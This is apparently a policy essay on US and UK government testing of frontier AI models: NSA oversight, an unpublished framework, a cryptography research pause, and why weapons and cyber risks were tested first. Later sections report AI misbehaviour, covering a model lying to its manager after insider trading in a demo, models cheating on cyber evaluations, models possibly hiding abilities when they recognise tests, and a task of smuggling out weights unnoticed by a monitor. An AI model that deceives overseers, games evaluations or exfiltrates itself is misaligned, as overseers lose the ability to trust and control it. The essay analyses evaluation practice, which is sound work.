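Those models were still offline as OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6, with an open release planned for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was trying to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed that month.

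The delay of about two weeks was well within the 30 days in the order. But the order described a preview before trusted partners received a model, and here the government was influencing the later release from partners to the public. It did so before the framework meant to govern such cases was ready.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework in time for the 1 August deadline but would not release it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is not classified, though the benchmark and the thresholds are, so the White House was withholding it by choice, not because the law required it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but smaller developers had no text showing what the government would ask of them.

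One term did become public that week. The White House told major developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). On the same day, Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted American open models to become the world's first choice. He called them "vital" to start-ups that might otherwise lack access to advanced systems.

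Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is worth more for open models than for closed ones. The practical arguments for the exclusion are that Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer, and that a review slowing only American open models could let Chinese ones take the market. CAISI can still test an open model after release without anyone's permission, but by then attackers can have it too.

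Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary online service, running a copy on a government network, or receiving a model for security testing. Kosiba did not name any companies, say whether one had supplied an unreleased model, or confirm that the new programme was fully running.

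The same article, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA was also experimenting with Mythos for its own work, testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This experience could make its tests of models more realistic, because people who try a model on hard problems learn what it can do. It also gives the agency an interest in the results, because a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable to a spy agency, especially before other people can use it to find and fix the same flaws. The order lets companies and the government agree limits on use, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders do not know whether those limits rule out intelligence work.

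Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, and Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often litigates over executive power, sued over it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding information in early November. Since the framework document is not classified, the government would need another ground for withholding it, such as protecting companies' commercial secrets.

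### Licensing in all but name

Critics concluded from these events that the United States now licensed frontier models without admitting it. Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the longest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now decides in secret what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He also argues that after the letter to Anthropic, every other developer understood what the consequences of refusing might be.

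Conner worries most about favouritism. Nobody outside the administration could stop it from naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or from holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical. But the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February, so suspicion about its motives in June was predictable. Allies of the administration denied any connection.

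The administration's formal answer is clause (c), which disclaims any licensing power. Cairncross gave its practical answer in Las Vegas, where he said a regulatory regime would "strangle" innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. He called for a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly to problems. The speed of AI progress lends his argument some support, since a fixed list of hacking tasks would have become too easy several times during 2026.

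The critics are wrong in the narrow sense that no law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. But OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request two weeks after a competitor lost its two best products, and then waited for approval. Pressure is the more natural explanation, although OpenAI may also have valued the government's goodwill or shared its concerns.

In some respects developers would be better off with a real licence, because applicants for one can normally read the standard, expect a decision by a deadline and appeal if they lose. Developers can do none of these under the June order. The order also has no rule for cases where testers and the company still disagree about a flaw when the 30 days run out. The company could presumably release the model anyway, but it would risk another letter.

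The two sides are closer on whether the government should be able to restrict models than the word "licensing" suggests. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a transparent process set out in law. Both object to the government using this power without published rules. Cairncross's argument about speed supports letting testers revise their methods quickly, but it does not justify denying a company an explanation or an appeal.

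### Who checks the NSA

Even people who trust the NSA's intentions might doubt that it should check its own work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside party with the right technical knowledge can catch a mistake.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that no other agency is as capable. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models and handle an encryption crisis. It has tens of thousands of people at its Fort Meade headquarters, and some of its best tools have long been highly classified. VandeHei's claim is probably true for code-breaking but exaggerated for ordinary hacking tests, since CAISI had run dozens of evaluations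 on a small budget.

However, skill at breaking into systems does not guarantee a sound test. UK AISI has highly skilled testers, but in July it found that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. It published the problem, so other testers could learn from it. If the NSA's benchmark had the same fault, the agency might base a threshold on misleading scores, and no outsider would be able to notice.

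To keep the secrets inside the system, Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the MITRE corporation. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares the arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme under which the government approves cloud services for federal use.

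She acknowledges that another layer would take time and money. The centres would also not be fully independent. They have no stake in whether a company's model passes, but the government funds them, and some already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking. They would be well placed to find technical errors but less able to resist a sponsor that wanted a particular answer.

Bearman also wants outside evaluators, mainly because he doubts that government testers can keep up with the number of new models, and he proposes standards for giving qualified outsiders access. He also wants longer reviews, since outside evaluators have sometimes struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that companies allowed them. Sacks would presumably object, because he supported the order only after Trump had shortened the reviews. More testers working at once could get more done within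 30 days, so adding outside evaluators might partly make up for not extending the reviews.

Liu's other, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a power company could then see whether it qualified. This would address part of Conner's worry about favouritism without revealing anything about how to attack a computer.

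On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline. The accord may improve scrutiny of the companies, but it does not assign anyone to check the NSA's benchmark.

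### The encryption discoveries

In December the public learned that the NSA had asked companies to stop a line of research, in addition to testing their models.

Encryption protects a message with a mathematical problem that is easy to set but extremely hard to solve without the key. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut that reduces the work of solving the problem. It can be serious even if the remaining work is still too much for today's computers, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once the methods improve. Post-quantum cryptography is a newer family of encryption methods that relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

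On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed the next day that there was a new discovery. Officials in both countries saw no immediate threat (Tsai, 2026; Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

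Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards, and they planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years early.

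The statement shows how a cryptography test differs from the hacking tests that governments usually run. When a model succeeds on a practice network, testers learn only about the model, but a model that succeeds against real cryptography may have produced a new attack on systems that everybody uses, which makes the result a secret worth stealing. This gives the NSA a better reason to be involved in these tests than in most others. It also means that halting the research would halt part of the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point, saying that they test these abilities to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time.

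### The reported pause

The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause, but several news organisations had already reported one. The Information wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography, and The New York Times added on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. A Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources as saying that Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

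The NSA was also considering lasting rules, according to the same sources. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would see any significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

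The legal basis is unclear too. Officials could not ordinarily classify a company's mathematics, because the government does not own or control it, and cryptography has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The government might rely on contracts or export controls instead. In the 1990s it tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

Altman defended the government's role. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has a strong interest in it, and said officials were right to decide "who sees what when". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort to maintain a monopoly over the math will fail because foreign companies can do the same research.

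Soghoian is probably right about the long run. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests a capable competitor could too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, a pause of that length would use up about two-thirds of the lead.

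The pause could still help if it gave banks, hospitals and governments time to change their encryption before an attack became practical. But it also stops American researchers from learning which systems are weakest and should change first. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had reportedly just slowed their own research, cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

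American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who often cannot get a US security clearance. One source told Reuters that the government might classify some cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the research to American staff.

### Did the NSA slow unreleased models?

VandeHei's report of 6 December went further than the others. He wrote that the NSA "scrutinizes — and occasionally slows" unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and compared this to a secret regulatory regime. By his account, the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and private talks about encryption had begun in the summer. He also reported that at least three companies had told the NSA and CAISI they were making faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly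 could with enough computing power.

The NSA denied part of this two days later. It told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the companies to protect their models, research and staff from foreign intelligence services. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency as wanting American technology to develop "at full speed with confidence". In the published parts of its statement, the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause in cryptography research or delayed any particular model.

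The evidence for the pause is fairly strong. Several news organisations reported it independently, with details for each company, and Altman publicly defended the government's right to make such decisions. VandeHei's claim that the NSA had slowed several models is less well supported. He named no models and gave no dates, and "several" could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose delays were already public. The order for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the Commerce Department. Still, a hidden delay is plausible. An official had told Politico in September that American testing came first for every new frontier model, and a company that postponed a launch after a quiet request would have little reason to announce it.

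VandeHei approved of what he had found, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". Many people who worry about AI would agree that an expert agency should examine a powerful model before criminals can use it. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Under the rules the agency was considering in December, it would be the first to see any new way of reading other people's messages, and would help decide when everyone else found out.

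## Why these risks were the easiest to test credibly

When language models arrived, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies already knew a good deal about bombs, pathogens and hacking. Nobody knew as much about how people might lose control of AI systems or how AI might persuade a whole population. This suggests that governments tested for weapons and hacking risks first because they already knew how to judge them. The explanation fits nuclear weapons well, cyber attacks less well and biology rather badly.

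### The argument in premises

A test for a dangerous ability is credible when it meets five conditions:

1. The testers can specify the path from the ability to the harm.
2. Someone knows the right answers.
3. An authority that other people accept scores the results.
4. The testers can keep dangerous questions and results safe.
5. A known decision follows from a bad result.

The rest of the argument runs as follows:

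- For nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, agencies that already existed could meet all five conditions.
- For loss of control and mass persuasion, no existing agency could.
- Governments begin with the tests whose results people will believe.
- Therefore tests for weapons and hacking came first.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. Mass persuasion means that AI manipulates the beliefs of very large numbers of people.

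No institute appears to have published this whole argument, but British staff have stated parts of it. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, wrote in February of that year that it would start with risks that were "significant and plausible" and for which it had the skills or could find a partner that did. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the name changed, gives the potential for harm as the main criterion. It adds that the institute looked for work that others were not doing and for areas where government has "specific expertise, such as in national security domains".

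These statements are good evidence that available expertise influenced the choice. They do not show that anyone chose these risks because the results would be easier to believe, but that inference is plausible because a new institute has to prove its worth quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy paper, predicted that weapons and cyber tests would be a main focus of the institutes that year. It described this work as a test of whether the institutes could produce something that governments and companies found useful.

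### Seven risks compared

The table applies the five conditions to each risk, using what governments and companies have published.

| Risk | Path to harm | Right answers | Accepted scorer | Safekeeping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Weapons laboratories know it | Yes, largely Restricted Data | NNSA | Yes, by law | Unclear; Anthropic dropped its nuclear threshold in 2026 |
| Radiological | Short and mostly public | Yes, mostly public | NNSA | Yes | No separate threshold known |
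| Chemical | Fairly clear; production is a major obstacle | Yes, from chemists | Several bodies, none with the final word | Yes, private questions | Company thresholds |
| Biological | Partly clear; experts have misjudged which steps are hard | Mostly, from specialists and laboratory checks | Several bodies, none with the final word | Yes, private questions | Company thresholds |
| Cyber | Clear for many attacks | Yes, and a program can check them | UK AISI and CAISI, then the NSA from June 2026 | Partly; some agents reached real systems | "Covered" label and voluntary early access |
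| Loss of control | Partly mapped and disputed | For abilities, but not for a model's intentions | None | Partly; much evidence is company property | Some company thresholds |
| Mass persuasion | Partly mapped | In small experiments | None | Yes; little is dangerous to publish | Few thresholds |

The argument is strongest in its claims that the questions have right answers and that people accept the scorers. A weapons designer can mark a question about weapons, and few people would dispute the NNSA's competence to judge the answer.

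Testing is weakest as a basis for decisions, because companies mostly define their weapons thresholds in words, and no test score can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold defined that way. Microsoft, for example, describes its thresholds as qualitative. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), places a model in the "High" category if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert developing a new weapons threat or to a moderately skilled person developing a known one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Google had set out its thresholds only for biological attacks, although companies commonly treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category.

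UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that its longer-term ambition was to tie each threshold to a set of tests and define in advance which results would cross it. Companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, which many researchers consider a route to loss of control. Having a threshold therefore does little to distinguish weapons risks from the risks that supposedly came later.

Radiological risk has its own row because governments usually mention it together with nuclear risk, but a radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed radiological risk first when it announced the TRAINS Taskforce in 2024, and President Biden had assigned the subject to the Energy Department. But no government has published a separate test result for it.

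Restricted Data mostly does not cover devices that spread radioactive material from a hospital or factory, and textbooks explain much of the relevant physics. The main obstacles are getting enough of the material and surviving handling it, and a chatbot can do little to help someone get it. Radiological tests are easy to grade, but a high score would be weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

### How much depends on secrecy

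For nuclear weapons, secrecy affects nearly every condition for a credible test, because the law restricts both the answers and who may grade them. The same law also provides for keeping the answers secure. A company could publicly announce its decision, but the company itself would have to take the reason for that decision on trust.

Cyber tests need much less secret information. A program can check whether a model captured a flag, and CAISI and UK AISI published scores for years. Secrets are useful for planning the tests, since detailed work on paths to harm "often requires highly sensitive information" about those paths and about attackers, according to *Early lessons*. They are necessary if a test uses an unrepaired flaw. The NSA's benchmark and threshold are classified because the president ordered it, but an open test of hacking ability would still be possible.

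The British institute needed few state secrets to start testing biological risks. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, its own researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models released over the previous two years and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. For cyber attacks, the institute went to the security company Trail of Bits, whose staff divided an attack into separate tasks and compared models with experts on each. The experts judged how much a novice would gain without testing novices who had no model, a weakness that a security clearance would not have fixed. By February 2024 the institute had 22 partner organisations, including the technology company Faculty, which helped it test whether users could get past models' safeguards.

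The American institute also asked the public for advice on chemical and biological models. In reply, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) proposed a standard set of tests for dangerous abilities, methods to check that safeguards work, and tools to find highly sensitive biological data in training sets. It wanted the government to prioritise risks on the scale of a pandemic. A university centre could base this advice on published science. Classified knowledge of old weapons programmes might improve such tests, but biology testing could begin without it.

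People who make this argument also tend to confuse secret knowledge with secret questions. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it kept its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation", a problem that any examiner has. Hiding the questions takes secure storage and trustworthy staff, which a university or private company can provide. Only nuclear tests and a few cyber tests also need answers that the state keeps secret.

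### Loss of control and mass persuasion

Britain tested autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, without waiting for a classified body of knowledge. UK AISI reported in May 2024 that it had run these tests alongside cyber and chemical-biological tests in April, the month the NNSA began testing Claude. Two models could complete short tasks, such as simple software problems, but failed to plan and carry out longer ones, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*. Several models could solve hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones.

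The AI Security Institute later built a more direct test of loss of control. According to its research agenda, by 2025 it had 50 tasks covering the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. To find paths to harm, the staff used fault tree analysis, a method from nuclear power and aviation that starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. They could specify a path and score the result without using state secrets.

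It is much harder to test how a model tends to behave. At the Bletchley summit, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research demonstrated a model that managed an imaginary share portfolio. After receiving an illegal insider tip, the model traded on it about 70% of the time and often lied to its manager afterwards. But the institute warned that one simulated example is weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in real use.

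Real incidents are ambiguous too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaints, including that Anthropic wrote to Congress about cases in which Claude had hacked people. The company blamed a faulty set-up and said the cases were not evidence that the model had bad goals, but it later retreated from the letter. Experts can examine the same logs and disagree about such a case, whereas a nuclear physicist can usually tell whether an answer about uranium is wrong.

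Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the best case that nobody could test loss of control credibly. She works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may only have taught the models to pass those tests. She thinks the companies' claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should first produce more evidence.

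The difficulty is beginning to affect tests of weapons and hacking. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested could hide its knowledge of pathogens as well as any bad intentions. Whether testers can trust a low biology score therefore depends partly on the model's intentions, which they can't check against an answer key. Tests of dangerous knowledge were easier to trust when models were too weak to deceive the testers.

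The main difficulties in testing persuasion are scale and authority. UK AISI runs laboratory studies to measure how far AI can deceive people, form emotional bonds with them or influence them without their noticing. In one game, a detective chats with another player, who has been told either to be honest or to deceive, and tries to work out that player's gender. Either player can be a person or a chatbot. The game has a right answer, so the institute can count how often the deception works. But nobody knows how to estimate the effect on an election from that count, and people would probably be suspicious of a government that judged AI's influence on its own voters, whatever its methods.

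### Other reasons for the same choice

Britain's AI Security Institute mostly explained its choice of risks by the size of the possible harm. After its first year, it wrote that its tests targeted the abilities that would cause it "most concern". Its list included autonomous agents and effects on society as well as weapons and hacking. Severity explains this early agenda better than ease of testing does, because the institute took on subjects that were hard to test along with easy ones. Severity explains the nuclear tests less well because, although a nuclear explosion would be terrible, a chatbot would probably contribute little to one.

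Legal duties could also explain why American agencies tested these risks. Only the Energy Department's system could lawfully handle a full nuclear exam, and Biden's October 2023 executive order told the department to develop ways of evaluating whether AI could produce nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude six months later. However, Britain chose chemical, biological and cyber risks without any such order. Biden also gave the American duties to agencies that already had the expertise, so the duties are not really an independent explanation.

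Politics had more influence on what governments stopped testing. Early in 2024 the British institute published a study of biased career advice. Its researchers told a model about a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. The test took few resources, gave clear results and required no secret knowledge. A year later the government announced that the institute would not work on bias, and in June 2025 the American commerce secretary dropped discrimination from his institute's duties.

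The bias study counts against ease of testing as the main reason for governments' choices. The study did lack an accepted authority to say how large a difference was unacceptable, but the government could have looked for one, and its announcement presented the change as a matter of focus. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* suggests that the new name of Britain's institute may mark a turn from existential risk towards more mundane but urgent dangers. It includes persuasive disinformation among those dangers, along with biological weapons and hacking.

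The American institute also began with a wider purpose, though national security later became more dominant. An early staff member told Lawfare that the institute's mandate was to advance "the science of AI safety" through guidelines, research and tests before release.

Company warnings gave governments another reason to keep testing for biological risks. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* quotes an OpenAI report that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It also quotes Anthropic's judgement that its next model had a substantial probability of needing stronger safeguards. In an October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. These warnings came after testing had begun, so they help explain only why it continued.

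Given these explanations, the argument about expertise accounts for less of the order of testing than its premises suggest. It more convincingly explains who gets the final word. Anthropic came to rely entirely on the NNSA to judge nuclear risk, and the president let the NSA director decide which models count as dangerous for cybersecurity. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that its partnership with the NNSA could be a model for other "national security domains". No agency has enough accumulated knowledge about loss of control for companies to defer to it in the same way, so developers do their own assessments and invite outsiders to comment.

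The risks that are easiest to test are not necessarily the largest. The NNSA is unusually well qualified to test for nuclear risk, but the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium limits what a chatbot can add. A government that divided its effort according to how confidently it could judge the results would learn a lot about a danger to which AI may add little, and much less about the ones that worry many AI researchers most. A cheap nuclear test is still worth running, since even a small chance of helping a bomb programme matters, but the test's precision is a poor reason to put the nuclear risk first.

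### Credible to officials and credible to the public

An official with a clearance can read the questions, talk to the testers and see the answers, while the public usually gets a short verdict or nothing. Classification can therefore make the same test more convincing to the official and less convincing to everyone else.

A worked example shows how. Let *d* be a person's initial estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous, *m* the chance that the testers clear a dangerous model by mistake, and *c* the chance that they clear a harmless one. If the testers announce that they found no serious concern, the person should now put the chance of danger at:

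*dm* ÷ (*dm* + (1 − *d*)*c*)

Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and testers clear a harmless model 95% of the time. An open test with published methods clears a dangerous model 30% of the time. A classified test, which has better questions, clears one only 10% of the time, but only officials can check that figure. An outsider might think the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 80%, since the test could have a hidden flaw or officials could be reluctant to admit bad news. The outsider should then use the average, 45%.

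| Chance of danger after a reassuring verdict | Open test | Classified test |
|---|---|---|
| Official who can check the test | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Outsider who cannot see classified material | 7.3% | 10.6% |

The figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how much outsiders trust the agency. Outsiders who put its average error below 30% should also prefer the classified test, while those who trust it less should prefer a weaker test that they can inspect. Even the less trusting group learns something from the secret verdict, which lowers their estimate from 20% to about 11%.

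The official has an advantage only if the secret test is better, and secrecy excludes some of the people who might discover that it isn't. Mingyan Liu objected, in a piece published by the Federation of American Scientists, that nobody outside checks the NSA director's decisions. That objection also applies inside government, where a minister with a Top Secret clearance may be able to read the NSA's result but not tell whether a model cheated.

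Publishing test results can build a different kind of authority. Security experts widely cited the British findings on Claude Mythos Preview, according to The New York Times. They could compare the scores with those of other models and debate what the simulated network left out. CAISI was building a similar reputation until June 2026, when the White House told it to stop publishing reports.

Cotra adds that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If testers announce only an overall verdict, outsiders will struggle to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. She accepts that companies must remove some confidential details, but wants readers to see enough evidence to reach their own view. UK AISI has partly followed this approach on loss of control. In May 2026, for example, it published a report on how robust current methods of overseeing AI are and what might weaken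 them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on loss of control shows how outsiders can examine a risk without state secrets, using access that companies give them. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

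In October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report that deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued through eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Each claim needed its own evidence and judgement, since Anthropic had no set of known correct answers to offer.

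For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

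Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Readers could therefore see a detailed disagreement about the evidence, and no one has published a comparable one for the NNSA's tests of Claude. But METR could not settle the question the way a weapons laboratory can settle whether an answer about a warhead is correct. METR had no agreed method, no legal authority and no power to require a decision.

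An earlier METR review shows the value of letting outsiders check a company's evidence and reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too badly framed to show much. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests. Someone with a clearance might find a similar mistake in a classified evaluation, but outside researchers could not.

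Outside testers depend on developers that can refuse them access, so they "have to stay on their good side", as an expert puts it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The article links this dependence to short testing periods and limited access. A government laboratory with its own secrets has more to bargain with, although UK AISI's troubles in September 2026 showed that a state institute can lose access too.

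Deeper access can also mean that the public sees less of the evidence. In November METR published two assessments based on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

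A commercial secret affects the reader much as a state secret does, because the best evidence is missing in both cases. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The NNSA and the NSA could issue a similar statement with their verdicts, giving the broad kinds of evidence they used and how much of the conclusion rested on classified material. Some of those descriptions might be too sensitive to publish, but the agencies could at least say whether anyone outside the testing team had checked the result.
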